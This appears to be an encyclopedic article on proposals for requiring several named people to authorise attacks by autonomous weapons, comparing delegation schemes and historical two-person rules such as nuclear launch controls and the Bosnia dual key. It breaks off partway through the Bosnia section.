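# Multi-signature human authorisation of force by autonomous weapons

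## Autonomous weapons and how an attack is authorised

Multi-signature human authorisation is a proposed way of controlling autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets after a person has switched them on. People would decide whether to use force, while the machine would control its route, target tracking and the timing of fire. The weapon would stay locked until several named people had approved the same order. No conventional weapon in service is publicly known to work this way, and there is no settled literature under that name. The scheme's parts exist separately, some in military practice, some in cryptography and some only as proposals. Its effect would depend on what an autonomous weapon is and who approves an attack today.

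### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the standing policy on the subject. It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging a target means attacking it. Whether a weapon flies without a pilot or uses artificial intelligence does not affect whether it qualifies. A mine moored to the seabed can be an autonomous weapon in this sense, but an aircraft that crosses an ocean by itself and fires only when its crew gives the command is not.

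An autonomous weapon usually selects a target with software that compares sensor readings of heat, movement, shape or speed with a stored profile of what the weapon may attack. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains this process when it sets out the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition. If nothing in view fits the profile, the weapon does not fire. The person who switched it on has therefore approved a description, and may not know which object will fit it, or where or when.

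A remotely piloted drone, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not choose its own targets. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper watch video from the aircraft at a ground station, often in another country, and choose the target and release the weapon themselves. A homing missile falls between the two. The AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, first saw combat in 1958, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The pilot picks an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile steers itself to the heat of the engine without further help. Because the pilot chooses the target, American policy classes such missiles as semi-autonomous.

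The semi-autonomous category is broad. The U.S. Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and guide the warhead in, provided that an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may choose a group of targets rather than a single object. CNAS gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It releases 40 small submunitions over a cluster of vehicles. Each then searches for an armoured vehicle and attacks it, across an area of up to 15 acres when the release is high enough. The bomb counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the cluster, although nobody chose the individual vehicles.

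Under the directive, the operator can define the group as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not as a model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, tests this rule with the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt for them one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice, and notes that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the first target would answer for an unlawful strike. Any scheme of prior approval will face this problem, because the situation people approved can change before the weapon arrives.

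### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by the human's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle of detecting, deciding and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches three of these positions to the directive's categories.

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that a person has chosen. The primer places both the AIM-9 missile and the Reaper drone in this category, though the Reaper fits more obviously. The AIM-9 shows that the term can suggest more human involvement than it guarantees, because the pilot's role ends at launch, a few seconds before the missile strikes.

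With a human on the loop, the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Army's Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis system for defending ships, both in service since the 1980s, have automatic modes of this kind. Designers added these modes for raids with too many aircraft or missiles for operators to handle one at a time. CNAS notes that both systems can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

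When a human is out of the loop, nobody supervises the attack. CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule that the US Navy introduced in 1979, is a clear historical example. A crew anchored it in deep water and activated it. Its sonar then ignored surface ships, and the capsule released the torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. The present directive exempts mines, so it would not cover CAPTOR, even though CAPTOR fits its definition of an autonomous weapon. CNAS rates the danger of a wrong attack as extremely low because of where the Navy placed the weapon, since no civilian objects operated at those depths and friendly submarines knew where the minefields lay. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small flying munition, had no such controlled environment. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy any that matched its library. It passed its tests, but Pentagon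 leaders never fielded it because they feared that the risk of hitting the wrong thing would grow with the area and length of the search.

These labels are useful but imprecise. They have no agreed legal standing, and they do not correspond exactly to the word "autonomous". The directive's definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of it, while public debate tends to reserve the word for the second kind. An outsider also cannot always tell from the weapon which label applies. Outlook India describes a Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 in which, according to a New York Times investigation, people flew the drone towards a petrol station and software chose the object to hit.

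US policy does not require any of the three positions, although it is commonly believed to demand a human in the loop (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The policy directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase whose meaning is disputed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The review of weapon designs is a firmer control. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces may field them, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. US policy therefore already requires several approvals, but the officials approve types of weapon, not particular attacks.

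### From a political aim to a weapon release

Approval for a particular attack passes down a chain of command. *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), a policy report on human control over weapons, divides that chain into three levels below the political leadership. Strategic command turns a political aim into military objectives. Operational command turns those objectives into tasks for the forces in a theatre of war. Tactical command directs the units, people and weapons that come into contact with the enemy.

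Suppose a government wants to stop a neighbour from firing missiles at its cities. Its political leaders first decide whether to use force at all, which the UN Charter forbids between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. They decide that they may use it, and strategic command sets the objective of cutting the neighbour's capacity to launch missiles. Staff at operational command then study images of a suspected missile depot, check what the building is used for and who lives nearby, and estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger at different hours and with different bombs. A legal adviser reads the file. A commander with the authority to approve such targets accepts the depot, perhaps on condition that the strike takes place at night. A squadron at the tactical level then assigns an aircraft, a weapon and a time. The crew compare what they see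 with the file. If they see something unexpected, such as a bus stopped at the gate, they hold off and report it; otherwise they release the weapon.

Article 82 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to have legal advisers available to military commanders, when necessary, but gives the advisers no veto. How much weight their advice carries depends on their training, the operation and the military culture around them, and the decision stays with the commander. The same is true of the analysts and weapons specialists. Many people may work on the file for one depot, but they do not vote on whether to attack it. Each commander passes a narrower permission down to the next, and one person holds the authority at each level.

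The targeting process takes days for a depot but may take minutes for a missile launcher spotted on a road. Military staffs call the slow process deliberate targeting and the fast one dynamic targeting. The steps are largely the same, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for analysis. When a unit meets the enemy directly or comes under fire, soldiers act faster still, skipping the targeting process and following rules they already have.

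### The rules that travel with the order

Some of those rules come from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, which includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

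Rules of engagement are a state's instructions to its forces about when, where, against whom and with what they may use force. They must stay within the law and are often much stricter than it. In the invented war above, the government might forbid any shot across a third country's border, or require a senior general to approve every strike in a city, because it fears a wider war or the loss of an ally. IHL requires neither restriction. Rules of engagement are therefore one of the main ways politicians' judgement reaches a crew they will never speak to.

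Air defence units in the United States and other NATO countries also use a much terser instruction, the weapons control status, which a commander sets to one of three levels. Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire at targets positively identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. Moving from tight to free reverses the burden of proof, because an unidentified aircraft becomes a permissible target.

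A commander can set a different status for each kind of target, such as "free" against ballistic missiles and "tight" against aircraft. With one short message, the commander then permits an unknown number of future engagements. When a Patriot battery is in automatic mode, this arrangement is already close to later proposals for autonomous weapons, in which people set the conditions in advance and the machine handles the individual shots while a crew watches.

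### One approver, and too little time

Letting one commander make each decision is quick, and it is clear afterwards who decided. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes, whatever automated tools they use.

A single person authorising an attack can be wrong. In 1988 the American Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. CNAS blames cognitive overload among the commanders, who were dealing with several apparent threats at once close to a civilian air route. According to an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that CNAS cites, about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces resulted from misidentified targets, and people made most of those identifications. CNAS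 concludes that better automation might have helped, which is a fair reading of the evidence and a reason not to assume that more human involvement always means fewer mistakes.

An approver can also act without authority, or be deceived by a decoy on the ground, a false radar track or an order that only seems to come from headquarters. The U.S. Department of Defense requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm an unauthorised party could do with the weapon. This protection is aimed mainly at outsiders and does much less to stop an officer with valid credentials who decides to exceed the rules of engagement.

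A closer human check on every shot is the obvious remedy for these problems, but there may not be time for one. Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes because a large raid leaves no time for such checks. The revised doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed goes further and raises the possibility of completely autonomous systems, which it says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that for now a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Poor communications can also prevent a human check. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that much of the military appeal of autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or an enemy is jamming them. In those places, a request for approval may never arrive.

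One proposed answer is a quorum, the rule that at least *m* out of *n* named people must approve before something can happen. With a 3-of-5 quorum, one mistaken or disloyal officer cannot release the weapon alone, and if two signatories are asleep or out of contact, the other three can still approve its release. Requiring a quorum for every shot would make the problem of speed worse, because three people take longer to agree than one takes to decide. Its advocates therefore need the signatories to approve an authorisation order instead of each shot. The order fixes what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and leaves the remaining decisions to the weapon.

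## Dividing decisions between machine tactics and human strategy

Anyone who writes an authorisation order has to decide which choices people make before launch and which they leave to the weapon. Published proposals divide these choices in three main ways: a person approves each engagement, approves a class of targets within a set area and time, or sets only the mission.

An invented example helps to compare them. A brigade commander has 20 drones, each carrying one warhead, and wants them to attack enemy armoured vehicles in a 10-by-10-kilometre square of countryside over the next two hours. The square contains farmland, a wood, a small town with a tractor repair yard, and a road that civilians still use. Its eastern edge is one kilometre from the border of a neutral country. The square is about 1,600 times the area one CBU-105 bomb can cover, but smaller than the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack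 System's search area.

### Where the line can fall

Under approval of each engagement, the drones fly, search and track by themselves. When a drone finds something that fits its stored profile of an armoured vehicle, it sends back a picture, and a person allows or forbids the attack. If each drone finds one vehicle, people face 20 decisions in 120 minutes, or one every six minutes. A quorum of three would raise that to 60 individual approvals. Real targets would also arrive unevenly, and a column leaving the wood could present ten within a minute. Annett and Giordano (2025) defended this arrangement in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay from the US National Defense University. They would give machines freedom in sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval before a machine designates or attacks a target.

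Some Ukrainian weapons already operate with less human control in the last moments of an attack, as Michael Horowitz described in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. If jamming cuts the link to the operator in the last kilometre, the weapon can continue to its target and hit it, perhaps using a library of targets it may attack.

When people approve a class of targets, the order might read "enemy tanks and armoured personnel carriers, inside the square, from 14:00 to 16:00". The drones then decide whether an object belongs to the class, which vehicles to attack, in what order and from what direction. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, defends a roughly similar arrangement, in which a human gives the initial command to attack and the robot then has some choice in how it acts. Thurnher, in *Joint Force Quarterly*, thinks the law would permit such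 robots in most circumstances, but urges operational commanders to add their own control measures so that someone remains accountable.

The legal case for approving a class rests on foresight. According to DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a text from a Pentagon institute for security studies, international humanitarian law requires commanders to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, but does not require the weapon to have intentions. By that test, the commander might be justified in sending the drones over the farmland, where any armoured vehicle is probably the enemy's, but not over the town.

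If humans approve only the mission, the commander tells the drones to stop the enemy brigade from reaching the river before dark, and the drones choose whether to attack tanks, fuel lorries, a bridge or a headquarters. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) describes a division in which human operators keep the overall mission and the high-level decisions, and autonomous systems perform assigned tasks. That division could leave the same choices to the drones if an "assigned task" may be broad enough. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2014) goes much further and defends the automation of war itself, on the ground that designers can build machines without the biases and failings of people. Few other writers defend giving machines so much authority.

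### The weapons control status argument

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues in The Blaze (2026) that armed forces need no new framework for choosing among these arrangements. They already have the weapons control statuses of air defence (hold, tight and free), under which the commander exercises the controlling judgement by choosing a status, not by deciding on each shot. Thibeau proposes that commanders also set a status for autonomous weapons, and that the surroundings determine which one they may choose.

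He contrasts the Taiwan Strait with the centre of Tehran. He imagines the strait as a declared war zone with little civilian traffic. The targets there are large warships with recognisable signatures, and incoming missiles arrive too fast for any human operator to respond, so he would accept "tight" or even "free". In Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, he would impose "hold", so that a person authorises each engagement. He wants military doctrine to state that the responsible commander sets the status, that the difficulty of telling targets from civilians limits the choice, and that the most permissive settings are available only where telling them apart is simple.

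Brian Michelson, a retired US Army officer, had earlier made a similar proposal, which he calls variable autonomy, in *The Strategy Bridge*. Besides the three statuses, he suggests an adjustable threshold for how certain the machine must be about a target before it may fire without human authorisation. The philosopher Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he grants in *Robots and Respect* that the case for letting them choose targets in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually admitted.

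The argument's strengths are that commanders know the vocabulary and that a status is, in Thibeau's phrase, "a decision with a name and an owner". But his maritime example leaves out much of the difficulty. Merchant ships crowd the Taiwan Strait in peacetime and would not all leave at once if war were declared. Misidentification also happens at sea, where the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker.

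"Positively identified" also means something different for a drone. A crew decides that a target is identified, often after radio calls and a check against flight plans, whereas a drone treats it as identified when a software score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold and know how often the software is wrong at that setting, in the given light and against the decoys in use. The three statuses specify neither the threshold nor the error rate.

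The ground also does not divide as neatly as sea and city. The invented square would need "tight" over the farmland and "hold" over the town, and a tank that drove from one into the other would change status while a drone was chasing it. If the commander set "free" for the whole square, a tractor that the software could not classify would become a permissible target. Thibeau's rule would rightly forbid that setting, but somebody would have to survey the square before choosing a status. The statuses also do not limit time or area. For those limits, Thibeau points to the Pentagon's policy directive, which requires designers to confine engagements to a period and a place that match the commander's intentions.

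### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes a much longer instrument than a status. People cannot follow a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, stay alert while an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at walking pace, or keep track of everything a swarm does at once. In each case, a nominal supervisor may have no real grasp of events. Devitt asks whether people could do their thinking beforehand and still be accountable for what follows.

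Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they later lost the ability to decide. The military version is an *advance control directive*, which a commander signs before the mission. It governs the machine during a stated period when people cannot intervene. Devitt lists nine kinds of content. For the 20 drones, the directive would describe:

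- the aircraft, with their range, sensors and weak points;
- the terrain and weather in which they work reliably;
- the missions it permits and the limits on them;
- the law and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals and tolerance of risk;
- who answers for functions the manufacturer designed and who answers for behaviour the commander authorised;
- safety procedures;
- what to do with damaged drones;
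- the records the drones must keep for later review.

The preparation matters more than the form. A team of commanders, lawyers, technical specialists and simulation experts would run the mission many times in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones until people could follow them. The team would use these rehearsals to write the decision options and the conditions that trigger each one. In flight, the drones would compare their sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, record any differences and carry out the authorised actions. They would hand over their records once contact resumed. The signing commander would need to know the system intimately. Commanders further up would need a summary of its main decision points, and Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility.

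Devitt argues that where the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, the weapon ought to have a directive that states the justification. She does not claim that any particular weapon is acceptable. She acknowledges that advance care directives in medicine have had some successes, including with dementia patients, but that a large body of evidence shows they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and few conversations are deep enough to cover the ways it may develop. She answers that machines differ from patients because designers can limit what a machine does, and a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

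That answer deals with only half of the medical problem. A drone that cannot depart from its directive is useful if the fear is disobedience, but dangerous if the directive describes a situation that no longer exists. Suppose the team rehearsed attacks on troop carriers, and an hour into the mission the enemy starts using the same carriers to move its wounded. The drones would still attack the carriers, because the commander signed a directive to do so. The same problem arises in Devitt's example of a decoy, where software may be 95 per cent confident that it has identified a truck when the enemy has set out cardboard wheels to fool it.

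The analogy is also weak because a patient consents to treatment of their own body, whereas a commander signs for harm to other people. Devitt notes that commanders risk legal responsibility and the psychological damage of having caused a wrongful death. Those risks may make them careful, but they do not turn the directive into anyone's consent. She argues more convincingly that a hasty or misleading explanation undermines a patient's directive, and that a commander who saw only part of the facts has likewise not really decided. That test would apply to every signatory of an authorisation order.

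### Synthesized command and its reversal

Annett and Giordano's *synthesized command* divides human control among three layers of overseers. System architects write the basic logic. Operational commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries. Field supervisors stay in contact during the operation and can override the machine's recommendations or halt it. The system also continuously archives its outputs and its operators' actions so that investigators can trace a bad strike back through all three layers.

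The 2025 version combined this structure with human approval for each engagement. Annett and Giordano accepted that approval would cause delays, but thought them worthwhile because only people can assess proportionality and the risk to civilians. For the 20 drones, engineers would have built the target recognition software, the brigade commander would have set the square and its limits, and supervisors would have judged every vehicle on a screen.

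Eight months later they changed their minds. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, they call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person sees only the options that remain. Requiring a person to approve every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes the machines attractive. They now want developers to build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, so that it shapes every automated choice.

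They express the idea in terms of signal processing. A machine's behaviour is a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy constraints, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), sets the strength of each frequency, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the machine's actual conduct. A commander worried about the town might use W(f) to reduce the drones' readiness to switch suddenly from one vehicle to another.

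The mathematics is closer to a metaphor than to a design. The article does not show how a rule such as "keep away from the school" becomes a weight, and S(f) means the supervisory constraints in the diagram but the resulting behaviour in the text. A weight also only makes conduct more or less likely, while a ban on crossing the border has to hold every time. Annett and Giordano mention "structured constraints" beside the weights, and most of the control would have to come from those constraints.

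A supervisor who sees one tank on a screen does not see the other vehicles that the software ranked lower, or the route that brought the drone there. This is a good reason to involve people earlier, but a weaker reason to remove them at the end, since a force could write the commander's limits into the software and still ask for approval before each shot when there is time.

### How far mission command carries over

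Defenders of wide delegation often reply that armies already delegate in this way. In *mission command*, a superior states the purpose of an operation and subordinates choose the means. Under US Army doctrine, which Michelson quotes in The Strategy Bridge, subordinates are expected to "exercise disciplined initiative within the commander’s intent". Michelson thinks commanders can grant autonomy to machines as they do to people, with the amount depending on the mission, the subordinate's ability and the number of civilians nearby. In his view, commanders would remain responsible for the result in either case.

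The comparison works well for route, timing and the assignment of drones to vehicles, which a good company commander would not expect headquarters to settle. It works less well for the choice of what to destroy, because a human subordinate brings more than skill to that choice. A lieutenant sent to stop armour at the river knows why the river matters. If the enemy column is surrendering, the lieutenant can see that the order no longer serves its purpose and ask for new instructions. Lieutenants must also refuse unlawful orders, and can face punishment in court.

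Devitt writes that orders to people leave room for interpretation, while orders to machines would have to spell out many more options and decision paths. Yet this brings her directive closer to the detailed plan that mission command was meant to replace. She recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where British forces came close to disaster following a detailed plan in phases. Listing more contingencies may make a machine more predictable, but it does not enable the machine to understand the purpose of an order as a lieutenant would.

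Applied to the invented attack, the proposals leave people with very different decisions:

| Proposal | What people decide | What the drones decide |
|---|---|---|
| Annett and Giordano in 2025 | The mission, its limits, and whether to attack each vehicle | Route, search and tracking, and which sightings to report |
| "Hold" over the town, as The Blaze would require | The status, and whether to attack each vehicle there | Route, search and tracking |
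| "Tight" over the farmland, as The Blaze might allow | The status, the area and the two-hour limit | Which vehicles are hostile, which to attack and when |
| Devitt's directive | Vehicle types, area, hours, acceptable risks and the conditions for each action | Which rehearsed scenario applies, and which vehicles fit it |
| Annett and Giordano in 2026, in Breaking Defense | The intent, constraints and weights in the software | Individual targets and timing, with no pause for approval |
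| Mission only | The aim and perhaps a deadline | What kinds of object to attack, which ones, when and how |

### Roff's strategic robot problem

Heather Roff's *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014) challenges the assumption, shared by all these divisions, that some part of choosing a target is tactical. Roff observes that most of the debate concerns whether a machine could spare civilians, and she looks instead at how armed forces come to regard something as a target. They set military objectives, then follow a targeting process that turns those objectives into lists of targets. Roff argues that making such lists is "inherently strategic". A machine that could do it would therefore take over more than the last step of an attack. It would undermine the existing command structure and make the people in it redundant, which gives armed forces practical and moral reasons for caution.

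NATO's procedures support her account of how targets are chosen. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes them as a series of filters. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets may enter the process. After the intelligence and legal checks, staff rank the approved targets by the commander's objectives. The council and staff therefore make political and strategic judgements long before anyone aims a weapon.

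Suppose the drones were told only to stop the enemy brigade. Destroying the bridge might be the quickest way. But the commander's own army may need the bridge next week, refugees may be crossing it, or the government may have promised an ally to leave it standing. A drone can measure the bridge perfectly and still have none of the information that decides whether to attack it. Roff's argument is very strong against having humans approve only the mission.

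The objection has less force against approval of a target class. Sari reports a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own target sets. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, they will take on only some of the later tasks, such as matching an object to a profile that people have supplied. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, accordingly treats the same process that troubles Roff as a means of keeping autonomous weapons under human control. The two positions are compatible if only people do the early filtering.

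Even the later tasks involve some strategy. If 60 armoured vehicles enter the square, the 20 drones must choose which third of them to attack. They could pick the nearest, the easiest or the ones most valuable to the enemy. NATO treats this ranking as part of target selection and ties it to the commander's objectives. The order would therefore have to include a ranking, perhaps with mobile air defence vehicles first, or the drones would set one by default.

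Roff's problem can also arise at headquarters, before any drone takes off. Before a conflict, Israel's armed forces store thousands of targets in AI-enabled databases that track and update them, according to RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), and American forces use the Maven Smart System to manage and automate parts of their targeting. Sari finds that no existing system automates the whole selection process. But if software proposes the target class, the square and the ranking, and people merely accept them, the people who sign the order have only nominal control over strategy.

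In a later essay, *Autonomous weapons*, Roff (2015) separates this question from accuracy. A human chooses where a precision bomb will land, and its precision affects only how likely it is to hit that spot. With an autonomous weapon, she writes, the choice of target is itself the issue. She also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "combatant" is not a visual category. A tank has a shape and a heat signature, which makes the invented example about as favourable to machines as a land battle can be. An order to attack fighters without uniforms would require the drones to recognise a role that people play, which no stored profile could identify.

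### How much one approval can cover

Approving a target class also raises the question of how much one approval can cover. Roff and Richard Moyes, who heads the campaign group Article 36, addressed this in a 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They read the law as requiring people to take precautions for each attack, at the tactical level. On their reading, a general's order at the strategic or operational level cannot replace that judgement. Approving only the mission is therefore not enough, because a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to.

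It does not automatically rule out the commander's order for the square, because one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. Roff and Moyes concede that the law does not fix how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last. They fear that, with autonomous weapons, the word "attack" will come to cover so much that the commander knows almost nothing about where force will be used. Strikes on one column within ten minutes look like a single attack, but twenty strikes on scattered vehicles over two hours look much more like twenty attacks, even under one signature.

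Sari finds a related difficulty in the duty to verify targets. He divides that duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and confirming that the object under attack is the one assessed in the earlier steps. Before launch, the commander can decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but nobody can confirm that a particular object is an enemy tank because it has not been found yet. Sari concludes that the duty cannot end when someone activates the weapon, although the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must complete it by then.

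The same gap affects proportionality, because a commander who does not know which vehicle the drone will attack cannot weigh the harm to people nearby. The approved class includes both a tank in an empty field and a tank outside the town's bakery. The order could narrow the gap by excluding the town or shortening the window. Otherwise, a person or the drone must make the remaining checks during the flight. Whether the law lets a machine make them is part of the wider dispute over meaningful human control.

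### When one strike can widen a war

A lawful and accurate attack can still be a political disaster, because a choice that is tactical by any ordinary definition can have strategic consequences. Suppose an armoured vehicle near the square's eastern edge is being used by the neutral country's military observers, who have borrowed it from the enemy and have not repainted it. A drone correctly matches the vehicle to its target profile and destroys it. The attack kills soldiers from the neutral country and gives its government a reason to enter the war.

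Roff's *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality* (2015) makes a broader version of the objection. She argues that fighting with autonomous weapons would damage the prospects of a peaceful settlement, probably start an arms race and harm states outside the conflict. She considers these effects serious enough to rule out waging even a clearly defensive war with such weapons. Her conclusion depends on a forecast of how other states would react. It also concerns a state's decision to use the weapons at all, so it only indirectly supports the fear that a single strike could widen a war.

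Defenders can fairly answer that human crews cause such disasters too. In The Strategy Bridge, Michelson imagines an AI-enabled helicopter attacking a site full of civilians, then points out that an American gunship did roughly this in 2015, when it struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. He proposes the ordinary military remedy, in which commanders restrict their forces so that tactical missions do not compromise larger aims. The level of approval rises with the stakes, so that a lieutenant does not control nuclear weapons and a president does not have to approve every rifle shot.

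Such restrictions would help with the invented attack. The order could keep the drones two kilometres inside the eastern edge, and a more senior officer could approve any exception. But restrictions cover only the dangers that someone foresaw. A human crew might notice the observers' unfamiliar uniforms and hold fire without an order to do so, but a drone that matches vehicles to a profile would not. Twenty drones with the same software may also repeat one mistake several times before anyone at headquarters understands it. In the strip nearest the border, the commander would do better to keep approval of each engagement, even if some tanks escape as a result.

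## Earlier rules that required more than one person

Every arrangement compared so far could operate with only one commander's signature. Rules requiring a second person are older than most autonomous weapons. Many come from nuclear forces, where one wrong release would be catastrophic, and a few come from conventional air campaigns. The second person's power to refuse varied greatly among these rules, although people often describe them all as "two keys".

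### American nuclear weapons

The United States applies a two-person rule to almost all close contact with its nuclear weapons, from maintenance to launch. Two authorised people must act together to take any sensitive step. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, and either can stop the work by refusing to take part. The rule guards against theft, sabotage and one person's breakdown, but it works only if people carry out the checks. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and a crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours because people at several stages had skipped the checks that would have revealed the warheads.

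Permissive action links are coded locks built into nuclear weapons. The people who hold a locked weapon cannot arm it without a code that a higher authority controls, so neither a rogue pilot nor an allied government can use it alone. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered the locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The safeguard depends heavily on how seriously the code's keepers take it. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had once set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

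A Minuteman squadron has five underground launch centres with two officers in each. The two officers must act together to send a launch command, because the controls are too far apart for one person to work. Their joint command counts as one vote. Former launch officers say that votes from two centres launch the missiles at once, while a vote from one centre starts a delay during which another centre can cancel it. Two rogue officers acting alone could therefore succeed only if no other crew cancelled their vote.

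The president alone may order the use of American nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement, including the defence secretary's. The launch crews check only that the order is authentic. They compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safe, and if the two match, they are required to launch. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for a Minuteman crew, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

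No unauthorised launch is known to have happened, which is encouraging about the risk from rogue officers. No president has sent these crews a real launch order, so there is no evidence of how the rules would work under a reckless president, whom they were never meant to restrain.

### Thor missiles and the submarine B-59

Britain and the United States divided the launch decision itself. Between 1958 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. A British officer's key started the launch, an American officer's key armed the warhead, and each officer acted on orders from his own government. Either government could refuse for any reason. The arrangement protected Britain from an American launch from its soil without British consent, and it kept the warheads in American custody, as US law required. Crews brought most of the missiles to readiness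 during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but neither government ordered a launch, so the crisis did not show what would happen if only one of them did.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. In the popular version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer wanted to fire the torpedo, but the rules required three officers to agree, and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, refused.

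The witnesses support only parts of this account. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, recalled that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the torpedo made ready, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. Some officers from the other submarines doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, placed the danger later, when the submarine was on the surface and American aircraft flew low over it firing their guns. He described a possible misunderstanding but no vote. It is also uncertain whether a three-man rule existed, since the formal instructions reserved the decision for Moscow. Arkhipov may well have calmed a frightened captain, but that would support having a senior colleague present much more strongly than it would support a formal voting rule.

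### The dual key in Bosnia

During the war in Bosnia, the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground and had declared six towns, including Srebrenica, to be "safe areas". NATO had the aircraft. Under a procedure that NATO's council approved on 9 August 1993, the UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. After that, each air strike needed the agreement of two commanders, one from the UN and one from NATO, an arrangement known as the dual key. Kofi Annan later set out its history in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to General Assembly Resolution 53/35* (1999).

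NATO hoped that the threat of bombing would make the Bosnian Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials feared that the Serbs might capture or shell peacekeepers in reply. The officials also insisted on distinguishing close air support, which protects UN troops under attack, from air strikes, which hit more distant targets for a wider military or political purpose.

The first request for air support came on 12 March 1994, when a Serb tank fired rounds close to French peacekeepers at Bihać. The request failed only because the approval process, which nobody had used before, took too long for aircraft to help. The procedure worked at Goražde a month later. American F-16s bombed an artillery command post on 10 April, and the shelling stopped. It resumed the next day and stopped again after a second attack. The Serbs then took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

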